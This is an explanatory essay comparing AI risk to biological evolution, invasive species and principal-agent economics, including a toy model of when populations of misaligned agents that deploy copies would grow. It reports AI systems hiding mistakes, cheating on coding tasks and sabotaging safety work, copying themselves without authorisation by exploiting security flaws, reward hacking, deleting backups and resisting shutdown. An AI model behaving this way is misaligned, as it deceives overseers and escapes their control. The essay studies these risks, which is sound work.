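The dispute is largely about what controls these numbers. Boudry and Friederich think that people decide how often AI systems are copied and how often they are corrected. Hendrycks thinks that competition will decide how often they are copied and weaken people's ability to correct them. The equation cannot settle this because it is true by definition, for both tame and wild animals. Using it in an argument about AI is not evidence that the copying advantage of a bad trait is 1.2 rather than 0.9.

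### Evolvable AI

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels wrote in *PNAS* about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In the abstract, which The Living Library republished, they distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

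Developers already use evolution the way breeders do. They generate many versions of an instruction to a model, keep the ones that work best, vary those and repeat. The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result, so that the agents get better at improving agents. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that it is a breeding programme, because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce. He is right about this case on the definitions that both sides use.

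The main evidence for ecosystem scenarios comes from much simpler programs. More than thirty years ago Tom Ray built Tierra, a digital world in which self-copying programs competed for memory and processing time. Ray did not specify which programs should win. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* summarises what followed. Parasites evolved that left out the resource-intensive instructions for copying and used their neighbours' instead. The hosts evolved resistance, and then other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, and cheats invaded them.

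In a later system, Avida, each program had its own protected memory and earned rewards for solving logic problems. Adaptation and conflict also appeared there, and the struggle between hosts and parasites that evolved together repeatedly produced more complex abilities. Avida doesn't fit either of the two scenarios well, because researchers chose the rewards but not the individual winners. Many AI markets may be similar, with companies setting some of the rules and nobody choosing the overall result.

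These experiments are good evidence that cheating and parasitism need no biology, intelligence or malicious programmer. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI is close to evolving this way, because the programs in Tierra could copy themselves from the start. Hu and Rong (2025) note in *Spore in the Wild* that worlds like Tierra and Avida have typically stopped producing much that is new after an early burst. Some researchers attribute this to the worlds' isolation and think sustained evolution needs an environment that keeps supplying new information or energy. If they are right, the plateau gives little reason to expect the same of AI agents on the internet, where new information keeps arriving.

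Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also doubt that breeding will stay safe. Farmers select cows for milk and maize for size, and neither trait helps the organism escape from the farmer. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might help it escape from them. An organism can also manipulate a cleverer one without being clever itself, as the rabies virus does to mammals. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, therefore says the danger arises well before AI matches human intelligence.

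The same summary describes a problem with correction. Imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for whatever helps an organism escape that control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In the invented example of agents that hide their mistakes, if developers catch one in ten, each agent leaves 1.2 copies, of which on average 1.08 keep the tendency. An agent that was also good at hiding from the developers would leave the full 1.2. The overall share of agents that hide their mistakes could fall for a while even as the remaining ones became harder to catch.

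AI evolution could also be very fast, because an AI system could copy an improvement to every other copy of itself, or design a useful change without waiting for a lucky mutation. Boudry and Friederich treat such planned changes as a reason to call AI evolution less Darwinian. It could be both fast and less Darwinian, and being less Darwinian would not necessarily make it safer. Boudry and Friederich also suggest that advanced AIs might plan their own evolution. Selection would then not be blind, but people would not be directing it. For anyone worried about losing control, human direction matters more than whether the process is directed at all.

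### Domesticated or going feral

Boudry answered the *PNAS* paper in a 2026 commentary in the same journal. He had already made the case at greater length in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), where he wrote that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. He thinks that companies, regulators and customers all push AI towards obedience and helpfulness, sometimes to an annoying degree.

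One objection is that no single breeder controls AI. Anyone can copy and alter an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its internal numbers. Even if the developer selected the model for docility, a social media platform may then select versions that hold people's attention, and a criminal may select versions that get past filters. Boudry replies that medieval farmers had no central breeding programme either, and that thousands of breeders with different tastes are less likely to converge on one selfish type. When a criminal breeds AI for crime, the resulting harm still comes from a human purpose.

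This is a fair point about whether the process is blind, but it is less reassuring about the outcome. Platforms that compete for attention do favor similar traits. And if the versions that survive on criminal markets are those that evade filters, it matters little to the victims what the process is called. The distinction does affect the remedy, because harm from malicious breeders calls for measures against those people and the firms that serve them, whereas harm from AI that copies itself would continue even after they had all been arrested.

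On intelligence, Boudry points out that people have selected chess computers for strength for decades without making them any harder to control. This is one of his weaker examples, because he and Friederich had already observed that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it, and that developers have strong incentives to build AI that understands both. He also says that a desire for self-preservation or dominance must be either programmed or evolved over thousands of generations of blind selection. But the model that Anthropic trained to cheat on coding tasks began to hide its aims and sabotage safety work, although nobody had programmed this behavior and it had not evolved over many generations. Boudry would probably say that the model was imitating human writing and had no real drive.

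In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered that deception gives an AI system leverage over people whether the deception evolved or emerged from training. That leverage could help the system gain further abilities, including the ability to make copies that differ and pass on their differences. This seems right as far as it goes, because selection can act on a trait whatever its origin. A habit of deception that a model picked up from novels would spread if it helped the model's copies survive.

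In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that a moth's false eyespots count as deception because the genes behind them spread when predators are fooled, whereas a language model's future copying doesn't depend on whether it fools a particular user. This is mostly true of a single conversation, but less clearly true of a product line, because developers may keep whatever pleased users, as they did with flattery.

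Müller and colleagues also raise a problem that Christiano's breeding comparison faced. Breeders see only outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry agrees, and says animal breeders were always in this position. Here too, the comparison is reassuring only while developers can still correct their mistakes.

The two sides also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They add that Hendrycks, a leading AI safety expert, shares their "intuition", although their article's subtitle warns against leaving the threat to intuition. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, as when governments suspended a Covid vaccine over blood clots that the disease caused far more often. Still,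 he endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want absolute, centralised human control over all AI reproduction, which would presumably rule out open-weight models as they now exist.

Boudry even thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, meaning that it will reproduce without human supervision. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AIs hunting the feral ones, and he notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. AI systems depend on people for electricity, hardware and repairs, as a parasite depends on its host, so for now they are more like parasites than like cyanobacteria, which did not depend on the organisms they poisoned when they filled the atmosphere with oxygen. The parasite comparison would weaken if AI systems learned to maintain themselves,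 because they would then be competing with people for resources without needing them.

### What tests of self-replication have found

To copy itself, an AI system must obtain its own weights and software, move them to a computer that can run them, and start the copy there. To persist, the copy must then secure computing power and survive attempts to remove it. To evolve, the copies must also differ in ways that they pass on and that affect how well they spread.

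AI systems have copied themselves in tests. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which systems did so without explicit instruction, and a 2026 study in which models exploited security weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies of themselves. They say that none of this is yet a result of evolution, but that it makes a transition to an ecosystem scenario possible. The findings weaken Boudry and Friederich's claim that people fully control AI reproduction, because that control now depends more on permissions and security than on the systems being unable to copy themselves.

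In April the same three researchers had been more cautious. According to The Brighter Side of News, they wrote that known agents were not capable of full self-replication and that people still maintained them. The two statements probably differ mainly because of the word "full", since starting a copy on another machine is much easier than keeping a population of copies running for months against opposition. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* sets a stricter biological standard, arguing that computers cannot succeed humans unless they replicate without any human help and keep getting better at it. Successful copying in a test does not meet the requirement for continued improvement.

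No one has observed a population of AI systems that has lasted for many generations outside human control, with some lineages spreading faster because of traits they inherited. Nor has anyone observed commercial models becoming more power-seeking because power-seeking models sell better. Flattery is the nearest thing to a selfish trait that the market seems to have rewarded, but it fits both Hendrycks's account and Boudry's. Hendrycks lists appearing useful among the traits likely to spread, while Boudry cites flattery as a sign of how thoroughly people have tamed AI.

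Finding out which account is better would require records that developers do not routinely publish. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking each AI deployment for five properties: whether it can create new instances of itself, whether changes to them persist, what produces variation, what selects among the variants, and what access the system has to the outside world. They would also require developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records showing which instructions, memories and modifications each version inherited. Researchers could use these records to estimate how much faster agents with a given trait spread and how often retraining removes it, at least for agents whose developers can still locate every copy.

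## Ecology: populations of AI agents and invasive species

A population of AI agents can become more dangerous without any of the agents changing. Evolutionary biologists study which traits spread through a population, while ecologists study how many organisms there are, what they consume and how they affect other species. An ecological argument about AI therefore does not depend on the conditions for natural selection. A million identical agents could still use up a shared resource or overwhelm the people trying to manage them.

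*When the novelty wears off* (Dickie, Allen and Waller, 2025), for example, models a slow-growing native plant that coexists with the insects or diseases that attack it. Then a fast-growing plant arrives from abroad. The two plants do not compete, and neither evolves. But the enemies they share multiply by feeding on the newcomer, and the native plant cannot regrow fast enough, so its population collapses.

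### AI as an invasive species

Some people hope that humans and advanced AIs could strike a deal that benefits both, as many species do. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) think such deals need a balance of power or mutual dependence. A predator, for example, needs its prey, so it would harm itself by wiping them out. They consider invasive species a better comparison for AI.

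1. Predators and prey have different niches, meaning that they use different resources and play different roles. Developers deliberately build AI to do what people do, so it will occupy our niche.
2. When an invader with large advantages competes with a native species, the native usually ends up in a diminished role, if it survives.
3. Superintelligent agents would have immense advantages over people and would not need them.
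4. People could therefore be displaced, even if no AI wished them any harm.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* had already made the same comparison. Bengio and colleagues conclude that nobody should build superintelligent agents before finding a way to make them safe. They propose developing AI that explains and predicts things without pursuing goals of its own.

Records of biological invasions only partly support the second step. Pyšek, Hulme and colleagues (2020), in *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species*, report that alien predators are far more likely than alien competitors to drive native species extinct. *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* offers a theory of when a competitor might do so. The invader would have to compete strongly, resemble the native species ecologically and escape its enemies, and people would have to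 cultivate it intensively. AI could meet most of these conditions, especially the last. But the theory predicts local extinctions that come late, after gradual changes in population size, and global extinctions of this kind have been relatively rare.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that an AI determined to avoid being switched off might get rid of people because they could switch it off. That would be an attack rather than competition for a niche. The argument may be right, but it depends on what AIs would want, and invasive species provide no evidence about that.

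The word "niche" can also mean either the role a species fills or the resources it lives on. AI may take over people's jobs, but people live on food and water, while AI runs on electricity and chips. Unlike a bird that loses its food supply to an invader, a person who loses a job to AI goes hungry only if they have no other way to get an income, which depends on who owns the AI and how they share the proceeds. Even an invader that eats the same food as a native species may not displace it at once. *High Trophic Niche Overlap between a Native and Invasive Mink* found that an invasive mink ate much the same food as the native mink without pushing it onto a different diet, although this does not show that the native mink was safe.

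Humans also seem unlike the species that invaders usually drive extinct. *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023), a report for the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, found that invasive species had contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions and were the sole cause of 16%. Of the extinctions caused mainly by invaders, 90% happened on islands, whereas humans live on every continent and eat almost anything. But Pyšek and colleagues say island species are vulnerable because they have little experience of such predators and nowhere to flee. Humans may be vulnerable to AI for similar reasons, since they have never met a more intelligent rival and have only one planet. Extinction data on other species cannot show which of these comparisons matters more.

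Most introduced species do not become a serious problem. People introduced 971 bird species to new areas between 1500 and 2000, and 37% of them established themselves. Roy and colleagues count more than 37,000 established alien species worldwide and have evidence of harm for about 3,500. These figures should not be read as odds for AI, because developers select AI for ability and continue to support it after release. They are still useful evidence against the idea that a newcomer will normally take over.

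### Missing enemies and points of entry

A popular explanation for biological invasions is that the invading species has left its natural enemies behind. *Invasion triangle* defines natural enemies as the predators, diseases and grazers that limit a species by means other than competition. The nearest thing AI has to a native range is its developer's own computers, where staff monitor agents, revoke their permissions and shut them down. An agent running somewhere unmonitored would have escaped these controls, much as an invasive species escapes its natural enemies.

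Biologists are less sure of this explanation than its popularity suggests. *Machine learning with the hierarchy‐of‐hypotheses (HoH) approach discovers novel pattern* sorted 248 tests of it and found 105 that supported it, 101 that questioned it and 42 with inconsistent results. Dickie and colleagues write that an invader's advantage may last as little as 50 years, because its old enemies catch up with it and local ones adapt to it. People who defend computers could presumably adapt to AI agents much faster.

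More enemies would not necessarily help, though. Dickie and colleagues argue that fast-growing invaders can tolerate enemies that do much more damage to their slower neighbours, and this happens in their model. The puzzles that websites use to keep out bots may be a minor parallel, since they slow people down and AI models can often solve them. Defences against AI agents could do more harm than good if they mainly obstruct people.

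Pyšek and colleagues list six routes by which species reach new places, including deliberate release, escape from captivity and stowing away in transport. Most AI agents arrive by deliberate release, since companies sell them and publish open-weight models. An agent that got out of a test environment would count as an escape. Better containment would prevent escapes but not deliberate releases, so how much it would help depends on which route dangerous agents are likely to take.

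Roy and colleagues found that preventing invasions is the most cost-effective option, particularly in the sea and in connected waterways, where most attempts to eradicate or contain an invader have failed. The internet is more like a connected waterway than an island, so this part of the comparison supports caution about releasing AI agents.

They also found that some species start spreading only long after they arrive, for instance when a competitor disappears. A few years without harm would therefore not prove that AI agents were harmless. But anyone who expects a delayed invasion should say beforehand what would trigger it.

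One objection is that great inequality of power does not always end badly for the weaker species. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* points out that people could eradicate bees but have little reason to. Bengio and colleagues can reply that people need bees for pollination and have nothing to fear from them as a species. But people could switch an AI off or build a rival to it, and a superintelligence with robots might not need people for anything. The example of bees still shows that power alone is not enough to predict extinction, because the stronger party also needs a motive or has to cause the extinction as a side effect.

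### When a population of agents would grow

In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) derive three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' mathematical models of populations and ecosystems. This goes beyond analogies with animals and plants, which cannot be used to work out how many agents would be too many. To calculate any such indicator, someone has to decide what counts as a member of the population, what adds members and what removes them. A poor decision on any of these, or a poor model, makes the result unreliable.

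In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026), who work on the physics of intelligence at Harvard and NTT Research, make these decisions explicit. They ask when a population of misaligned agents that secretly deploys more agents would grow. The paper was partly a response to the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which agents coordinated without permission. They call their model a toy and do not intend it to predict real numbers.

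A member of the population is an active AI system that can help to add further members. A copy of a model's weights on another computer does not count as a member until it is running and contributing. A controlling program and its assistants count as one member if they act as one system. The population can grow by recruiting existing AI systems as well as by copying.

Suppose first that the agents work alone. In each round, every agent tries to add others and succeeds with probability *q*. A success adds *κ* agents on average, and the population loses a fraction *μ* of its members, perhaps because somebody shuts them down or their computing budget runs out. With *N* agents, the expected change in a round is

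*N*(*κq* − *μ*).

The population grows only if *q* is greater than *μ*/*κ*. With a loss rate *μ* of 0.2 and a gain *κ* of 0.5, agents must succeed more than 40% of the time. If they succeed 10% of the time, a population of 100 gains 5 and loses 20, while a population of 1,000 gains 50 and loses 200. Both shrink by 15%. Because the rate of growth doesn't depend on the size of the population, a developer could predict how a thousand agents would fare by testing one.

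Now suppose that all the agents cooperate on one attempt per round, and that a success adds *κN* agents. The break-even point is still a 40% chance of success, but that chance now depends on how many agents are working together. Crawley and Tanaka write it as

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)^(−*β*),

where *p*₀ is the success rate of a group of *N*₀ agents that somebody has already tested, and *β* measures how much extra agents help.

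They derive this formula by treating the job as a search through branching options. If each step offers *B* options, the number of possible paths multiplies by *B* with every step, so a group that does twice the work can look only slightly further ahead. They assume that looking further ahead turns a constant share of the remaining failures into successes, at a rate *ρ*. They also assume that the useful work a group does is proportional to its size, which requires agents to divide up the search and share what they find. Together, these assumptions give *β* = *ρ*/ln *B*.

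If ten agents succeed 10% of the time and *β* is 0.3, each doubling of the group cuts its failure rate by about a fifth. The group reaches a 40% success rate when

*N* = 10 × (0.9/0.6)^(1/0.3) ≈ 38.6,

so the threshold is about 39 agents.

| Agents | Chance of success | Expected gain | Expected loss | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 |
| 20 | 27% | 2.7 | 4 | −1.3 |
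| 39 | 40% | 7.8 | 7.8 | About 0 |
| 80 | 52% | 20.7 | 16 | +4.7 |
| 160 | 61% | 48.7 | 32 | +16.7 |

Every row describes the same kind of agent. A population of ten dies out and a population of eighty grows, even though the individual agents are equally capable.

These are averages, so chance could move a group across the threshold in either direction. A group of 45 would fail in 57% of rounds, and a single failure would remove nine members and put it back below 39. A small group could grow past the threshold with a run of luck.

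### The Allee effect in nature

Ecologists call a threshold like this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with Edith Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. *Estimating Allee Dynamics before They Can Be Observed* distinguishes it from the weak version, in which small populations still grow, but more slowly than larger ones.

Strong Allee effects, in which a population shrinks once it falls below a threshold size, can help people get rid of pests. If the threshold for AI agents were 39, defenders who cut a population from 100 to 30 could expect the remainder to dwindle. If a single agent could sustain growth, defenders would have to find nearly all of them.

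However, a population can benefit from numbers in one respect without having a threshold. *Demographic and Component Allee Effects in Southern Lake Superior Gray Wolves* explains that living with others might improve an animal's chance of surviving without making the whole population grow faster, because something else offsets the benefit. The same could be true of AI agents that cooperate well on a task, if working together also made them easier to detect.

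*The Evidence for Allee Effects* reports that there is conclusive evidence of an Allee effect in natural populations of 59 animal species, but that evidence for a critical density is lacking for most populations. Gregory, Bradshaw and colleagues examined 1,198 populations in *Limited evidence for the demographic Allee effect from numerous species across taxa* because theorists had come to assume that Allee effects were everywhere, though the empirical support was sparse.

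*Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth* notes that animals in sparse populations are hard to find, so biologists struggle to measure how well they are doing. Developers could count AI agents exactly in a controlled test, but they would have the same trouble finding and assessing any that had escaped.

### Scarcity and changing losses

Crawley and Tanaka assume that the supply of computers and other resources never runs short, so their population grows without limit once it passes the threshold. They say that this holds only over the range where scarcity is negligible. The usual correction in ecology, which *From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (2026) applies to simulated agents, multiplies the birth rate by

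1 − *N*/*K*,

where *K* is the number that the environment can support.

Applying the same factor to the gains in the worked example shows that scarcity can prevent a takeoff altogether, as well as limit how far one goes. If there is room for 1,000 agents, the threshold rises only slightly, to 43, and growth stops at about 436. If there is room for only 200, no population of any size can grow, because resources become scarce before cooperation has raised the success rate enough.

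The assumption that a success adds agents in proportion to the group's size is just as important. Crawley and Tanaka have in mind a shared obstacle that, once overcome, lets every member add others at the same time. If a success instead added five agents regardless of the group's size, a group of more than 25 would lose more than five members per round and shrink even if it always succeeded.

Losses may not be a constant fraction of the population either. A larger population is probably easier to notice, so the fraction lost would rise with size and slow growth. Crawley and Tanaka mention this possibility. The fraction could also fall with size, because defenders have limited time. Some prey are safer in large numbers because predators can eat only so many. Suppose defenders can shut down at most ten agents per round. Agents working alone with a 10% success rate add 5% to their number each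 round, so 200 of them would add ten and break even, and a larger population would grow. This population threshold does not depend on cooperation, and testing single agents would not reveal it unless the testers also knew how many agents defenders could shut down per round.

Cooperation could also stop helping. If a shared channel or a central coordinator became a bottleneck, each extra agent would contribute less than the last, and with a small enough *β* no population would ever grow. If agents in large groups got in each other's way, populations could grow only between a lower and an upper limit, about 761 and 2,610 agents in one of Crawley and Tanaka's illustrations. They point out that agents might avoid this interference by leaving some members idle or splitting into independent groups.

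### What researchers have measured

The model combines a few real observations with several invented numbers.

| Quantity | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Number of agents running at once | OpenAI ran about 10,000 on one mathematics problem |
| How success rises with group size | Published results for groups of agents, but on other tasks |
| A group's chance of adding members | Not measured across group sizes |
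| Agents added per success | Assumed |
| Fraction of agents lost per round | Assumed |

The evidence on group size comes mainly from OpenAI's results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents using its GPT-5.6 Sol model. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to results from two tests, software security and finding obscure information on the web, at five levels of reasoning effort. The formula fitted reasonably well, but many other curves could fit three points equally well, and neither test measured whether a group could add members to itself. Other researchers have found that success at reproducing software rises with group size up to 1,024 agents, which supports the general shape but has the same limitation.

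The fitted values of *β* ranged from 0.113 to 0.328 for web searches, but only from 0.025 to 0.069 for security. The 0.3 in the worked example is near the top of the web search range. Using the security values instead, with everything else unchanged, would raise the threshold from 39 agents to somewhere between about 3,600 and 110 million. Neither figure is a forecast, because the other inputs are invented, but the calculation shows that small errors in measuring how much cooperation helps would produce enormous errors in the threshold.

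Crawley and Tanaka's main recommendation is what they call population pacing. They want developers to increase the number of agents gradually in controlled environments, measure how capability changes, estimate the threshold and stay below it, repeating the process for each new generation of models. They are right in their central point that a good result with 16 agents does not guarantee a good result with 10,000. But the estimated threshold would be unreliable unless developers tested groups much larger than those in the published results, which is expensive.

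Such tests would also check the ecological frame itself. Unlike either of the evolutionary arguments, it predicts that a small population of agents running one model could die out while a large population running the same model persists under the same conditions. No one has observed this in AI agents, and Crawley and Tanaka say their ecological model cannot show whether any current population is near a threshold.

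Loss rates may be easier to study, because researchers can measure how quickly operators find and stop an unauthorised agent without running thousands of agents. Loss rates also strongly affect the threshold. In the worked example, raising the fraction lost per round from 20% to 30% would raise it from 39 agents to about 149. At 50%, losses would equal the agents' maximum possible gains, so no population could grow, however well its members cooperated.

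## Economics: delegation, incentives and incomplete contracts

An AI agent usually acts on somebody's behalf, and economists have studied for decades how such arrangements go wrong. They call whoever delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. For example, a company's shareholders are principals and its manager is their agent. Problems arise when the agent has different interests from the principal and the principal cannot see everything the agent knows or does. In this frame, the danger from AI comes from the terms on which people delegate to it.

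### How an agent earns a rent

Suppose a firm asks a saleswoman to win a contract. If she makes no effort, her chance of success is 0.5. If she works hard it is 0.8, but the work costs her the equivalent of 3 in lost evenings. The firm sees whether she wins but not whether she tried, so it offers a bonus *b* for winning and nothing for losing. She will work hard only if

0.8*b* − 3 ≥ 0.5*b*,

which means the bonus must be at least 10. Her expected pay is then 8, and after subtracting the cost of her effort she keeps 5. If the firm could watch her work, it could simply pay her 3 for trying. The extra 5 is an agency rent, which she gets because her effort is hidden.

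The rent depends both on her effort being hidden and on the firm being unable to charge her for failing, perhaps because she has no savings. If she paid the firm 5 in advance for the right to the bonus, she would end up 5 ahead after a success and 5 behind after a failure. On average she would gain 3, which would just cover her effort and leave no rent.

The firm may decide that the rent isn't worth paying. If the contract is worth 20, her effort adds 6 to its expected value and costs her 3. But the firm would keep just 8 after paying the bonus, compared with 10 if it offered no bonus and accepted even odds. It therefore offers no bonus, she doesn't try, and a possible net gain of 3 is lost.

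Economists call this problem of hidden actions moral hazard. Adverse selection is the corresponding problem of hidden information, as when the seller of a used car knows about a defect that the buyer can't see.

### Which terms carry over to AI

| In the example | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|
| The firm | A developer, a business or a user, often all at once |
| Hidden effort | Steps nobody checks, such as whether an agent really ran a test |
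| Hidden information | Material the agent has read and its principal has not |
| The bonus | The score during training, but nothing obvious afterwards |
| The cost of effort | Computing power, which somebody else pays for |
| The right to quit | Nothing obvious |

The strongest parallels concern information. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) consider teams in which one AI model hands out work to others. Each model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the supervisor never sees everything its assistants have seen, and it cannot work out their reasons from their internal numbers. Rauba and colleagues add that AI agents have schemed against people in tests, which they take as evidence of conflicting goals. The principal-agent model requires both hidden information and conflicting goals, and whether AI agents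 have conflicting goals is the more disputed of the two.

Pay is a much worse analogy for training. The bonus works because the saleswoman already wanted money when the firm hired her, and it leaves that want unchanged. Training changes the model itself rather than paying it for good behaviour. After training, a promised bonus can influence a model only if the model already responds to such promises.

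The right to quit limits how badly a principal can treat an agent. The firm has to pay the saleswoman enough to make up for her effort, or she will leave. An AI model can't resign or legally own anything, so its owner would normally collect any rent it earned. To keep a rent, the AI would have to divert something it could use, such as computing time or influence over decisions.

The standard theory needs little adjustment when the agent is a person or firm that uses AI. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) models an agent who secretly chooses which language model to use and how much computing to use on the task, while the principal pays a share of the result's value. Raising that share past a threshold makes the agent switch models. This is ordinary moral hazard, because a contractor who uses a cheaper model keeps the savings.

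### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

A perfect contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, so real contracts are incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) claims that reward functions, the rules that assign scores to an AI system's actions during training, are also incomplete. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to keep circling the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race.

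Reward functions and contracts have gaps for similar reasons. People who draft contracts can't foresee everything, skip unlikely cases that would take too much effort to think through, and leave out conditions that no court could verify. Designers of reward functions also overlook situations and limit their effort, and they leave out goals they don't know how to express in a form a system can learn from. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a mismatch between the reward and what people value is routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should look for the best incomplete reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

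That can mean rewarding an agent less for what is easy to measure. A garage can count repairs but can't easily check diagnoses, so paying mechanics for each repair encourages them to recommend unnecessary ones. A fixed salary may work better. By the same reasoning, the firm whose agent deleted its backups to save money should reward low costs less, unless it can also reward keeping the data safe. An engineer might instead try to make the agent better at cutting costs, which could make the damage worse.

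Another remedy in economics is to sell the business to the agent, who then bears all the consequences of the agent's own decisions. For Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, the AI equivalent is to give a system a much broader reward. For example, a program that labels photographs on a social network might also lose points for bad publicity or departing staff. This would discourage offensive labels that nobody had thought to forbid, but it would not cover harm that does not affect the company.

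Incomplete contracts between people work because law and custom fill the gaps. A robot rewarded for each box it carries across a room would knock over a vase in its path, because its reward function does not cover vases. A removal worker's contract doesn't cover vases either, but she walks around the vase because she knows that breaking it would be wrong and that she might lose money, her job or her peace of mind. Giving the robot a list of forbidden acts would not be enough, since breaking the vase might be right if the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore suspect that AI systems will need to be able to consult human norms as situations arise.

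This looks more achievable now than it did in 2018, because language models have learned norms such as not breaking vases. But the worker also had something to lose or cared about doing right, and learning the norm doesn't guarantee that a model has either motive.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also point out that the comparison is weakest when it comes to goals. Workers have their own interests, while designers choose an AI system's goal, so the system's goal should in principle match theirs. They conflict when the system acts on a reward that differs from what people want. A powerful system might then resist a correction, much as a builder may demand compensation for a change of plan.

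Another speculative idea is to treat an AI system's requests for human help as a signal. A misaligned system loses more than an aligned one by letting a person decide, so a willingness to ask might indicate good aims. Counting the requests would not work, because a misaligned system could ask only when little was at stake.

### Why the usual remedies may fail

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) examines incentives, monitoring and enforcement as ways of controlling human agents. All three face difficulties when applied to AI.

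Incentives work on people because people care about money, freedom and reputation. Developers could try to make AI agents care about money too, but this would create the conflict of interest that principals worry about. An agent that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. Kolt adds that harm often comes from incompetence. A bonus will not stop a customer service agent from giving wrong answers about an unfamiliar policy.

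Monitoring is hard because AI agents can act too quickly, and in too great numbers, for people to follow, and their actions may be hard to interpret. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but they can fail in the same ways, and people who trust them may check less themselves. Enforcement is also hard because a fine won't deter an agent that does not value money. The principal can still shut the agent down, but that may be expensive if the agent runs something important.

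In some respects, though, AI agents are easier to govern than employees. They can keep detailed records of what they do, developers can often read their intermediate reasoning, and researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with people. That reasoning may not reflect how an agent reached its decision, and it may be too long for anyone to read, but few employers have a similar record of how their employees think.

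Kolt proposes better records of how companies build and use agents, legal liability for the people and companies involved, and agents that respect the interests of people other than their users. Liability avoids the problem of motivation, since companies do care about money. But liability deters a company only if someone can trace the harm to that company and the company can afford to pay.

### Whether smarter agents leave people worse off

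In 2019 Paul Christiano described a gradual loss of control to AI. In his scenario, companies and governments use AI to pursue whatever is easy to measure, so a police system might reduce complaints while leaving people less safe. Some systems also come to seek influence, and people eventually lose the ability to correct them.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) objected that Christiano's scenario does not fit what economists know about agency. If agents do twice as much for their principals, the losses from imperfect delegation might double too, but the principals would still come out ahead. As Hanson read it, the scenario requires the losses to grow so much faster than the gains that people end up far worse off.

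Economists have found that delegation gets harder when, for example, agents can hide more, are harder to replace or can coordinate, or when outcomes are noisier. They have not found that smarter agents alone make it harder. Most of their models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the agents' rents are usually modest. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers would do better with stupid ones. He argues that anyone who thinks AI is radically different has the burden of showing why.

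In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied after consulting several economists. They made four main points.

- Christiano's scenario doesn't need unusually large rents. He told them that AI systems might earn ordinary rents and later use the accumulated influence against people. If an employee spends her wages on a gun and shoots her employer, the shooting is not an agency rent.
- The models seldom include an agent more capable than its principal. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's.
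- Most models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Many AI scenarios begin with an action nobody foresaw.
- The results are fragile. A small change in the assumptions can reverse them, so findings about managers may not apply to AI.

The saleswoman example supports Hanson's point but also shows that the models are fragile. Suppose the contract is worth 100 and the firm expects to keep 72 after paying her bonus. If a more capable saleswoman has a 0.95 chance of success when she tries, and the other numbers are unchanged, the necessary bonus falls to 6.7, her rent falls to 3.3 and the firm expects to keep about 89. But suppose she is instead better at succeeding without effort, so that trying raises her chance only from 0.7 to 0.8. The necessary bonus is then 30, and the firm would do better to offer no bonus and expect 70, slightly less than the 72 it expected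 with the less capable saleswoman.

Neither change is disastrous, because the firm knows what she can do and can always withhold the bonus. Suppose she can also forge a signed contract at a cost of 1. She then nets 9 from the bonus of 10 if she forges the contract, but only 5 if she does the work honestly. If the firm is unaware that she can do this, nothing in the model limits its loss.

The forgery example also shows why the economists whom Carlier and Davidson consulted expected little from such models. The disaster follows almost directly from the assumption that the firm overlooked something. The model therefore cannot be used to settle the disputed question of whether people will overlook a catastrophic action by an AI system.

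Hanson was not persuaded. He said he had only placed the burden of proof on those who think AI is different. He argued that real employers are often unaware of what their staff might do, and that if this mattered much, economists would have had good reason to model it. He also noted that the conclusions of supply and demand models follow fairly directly from their assumptions, yet economists find them useful.

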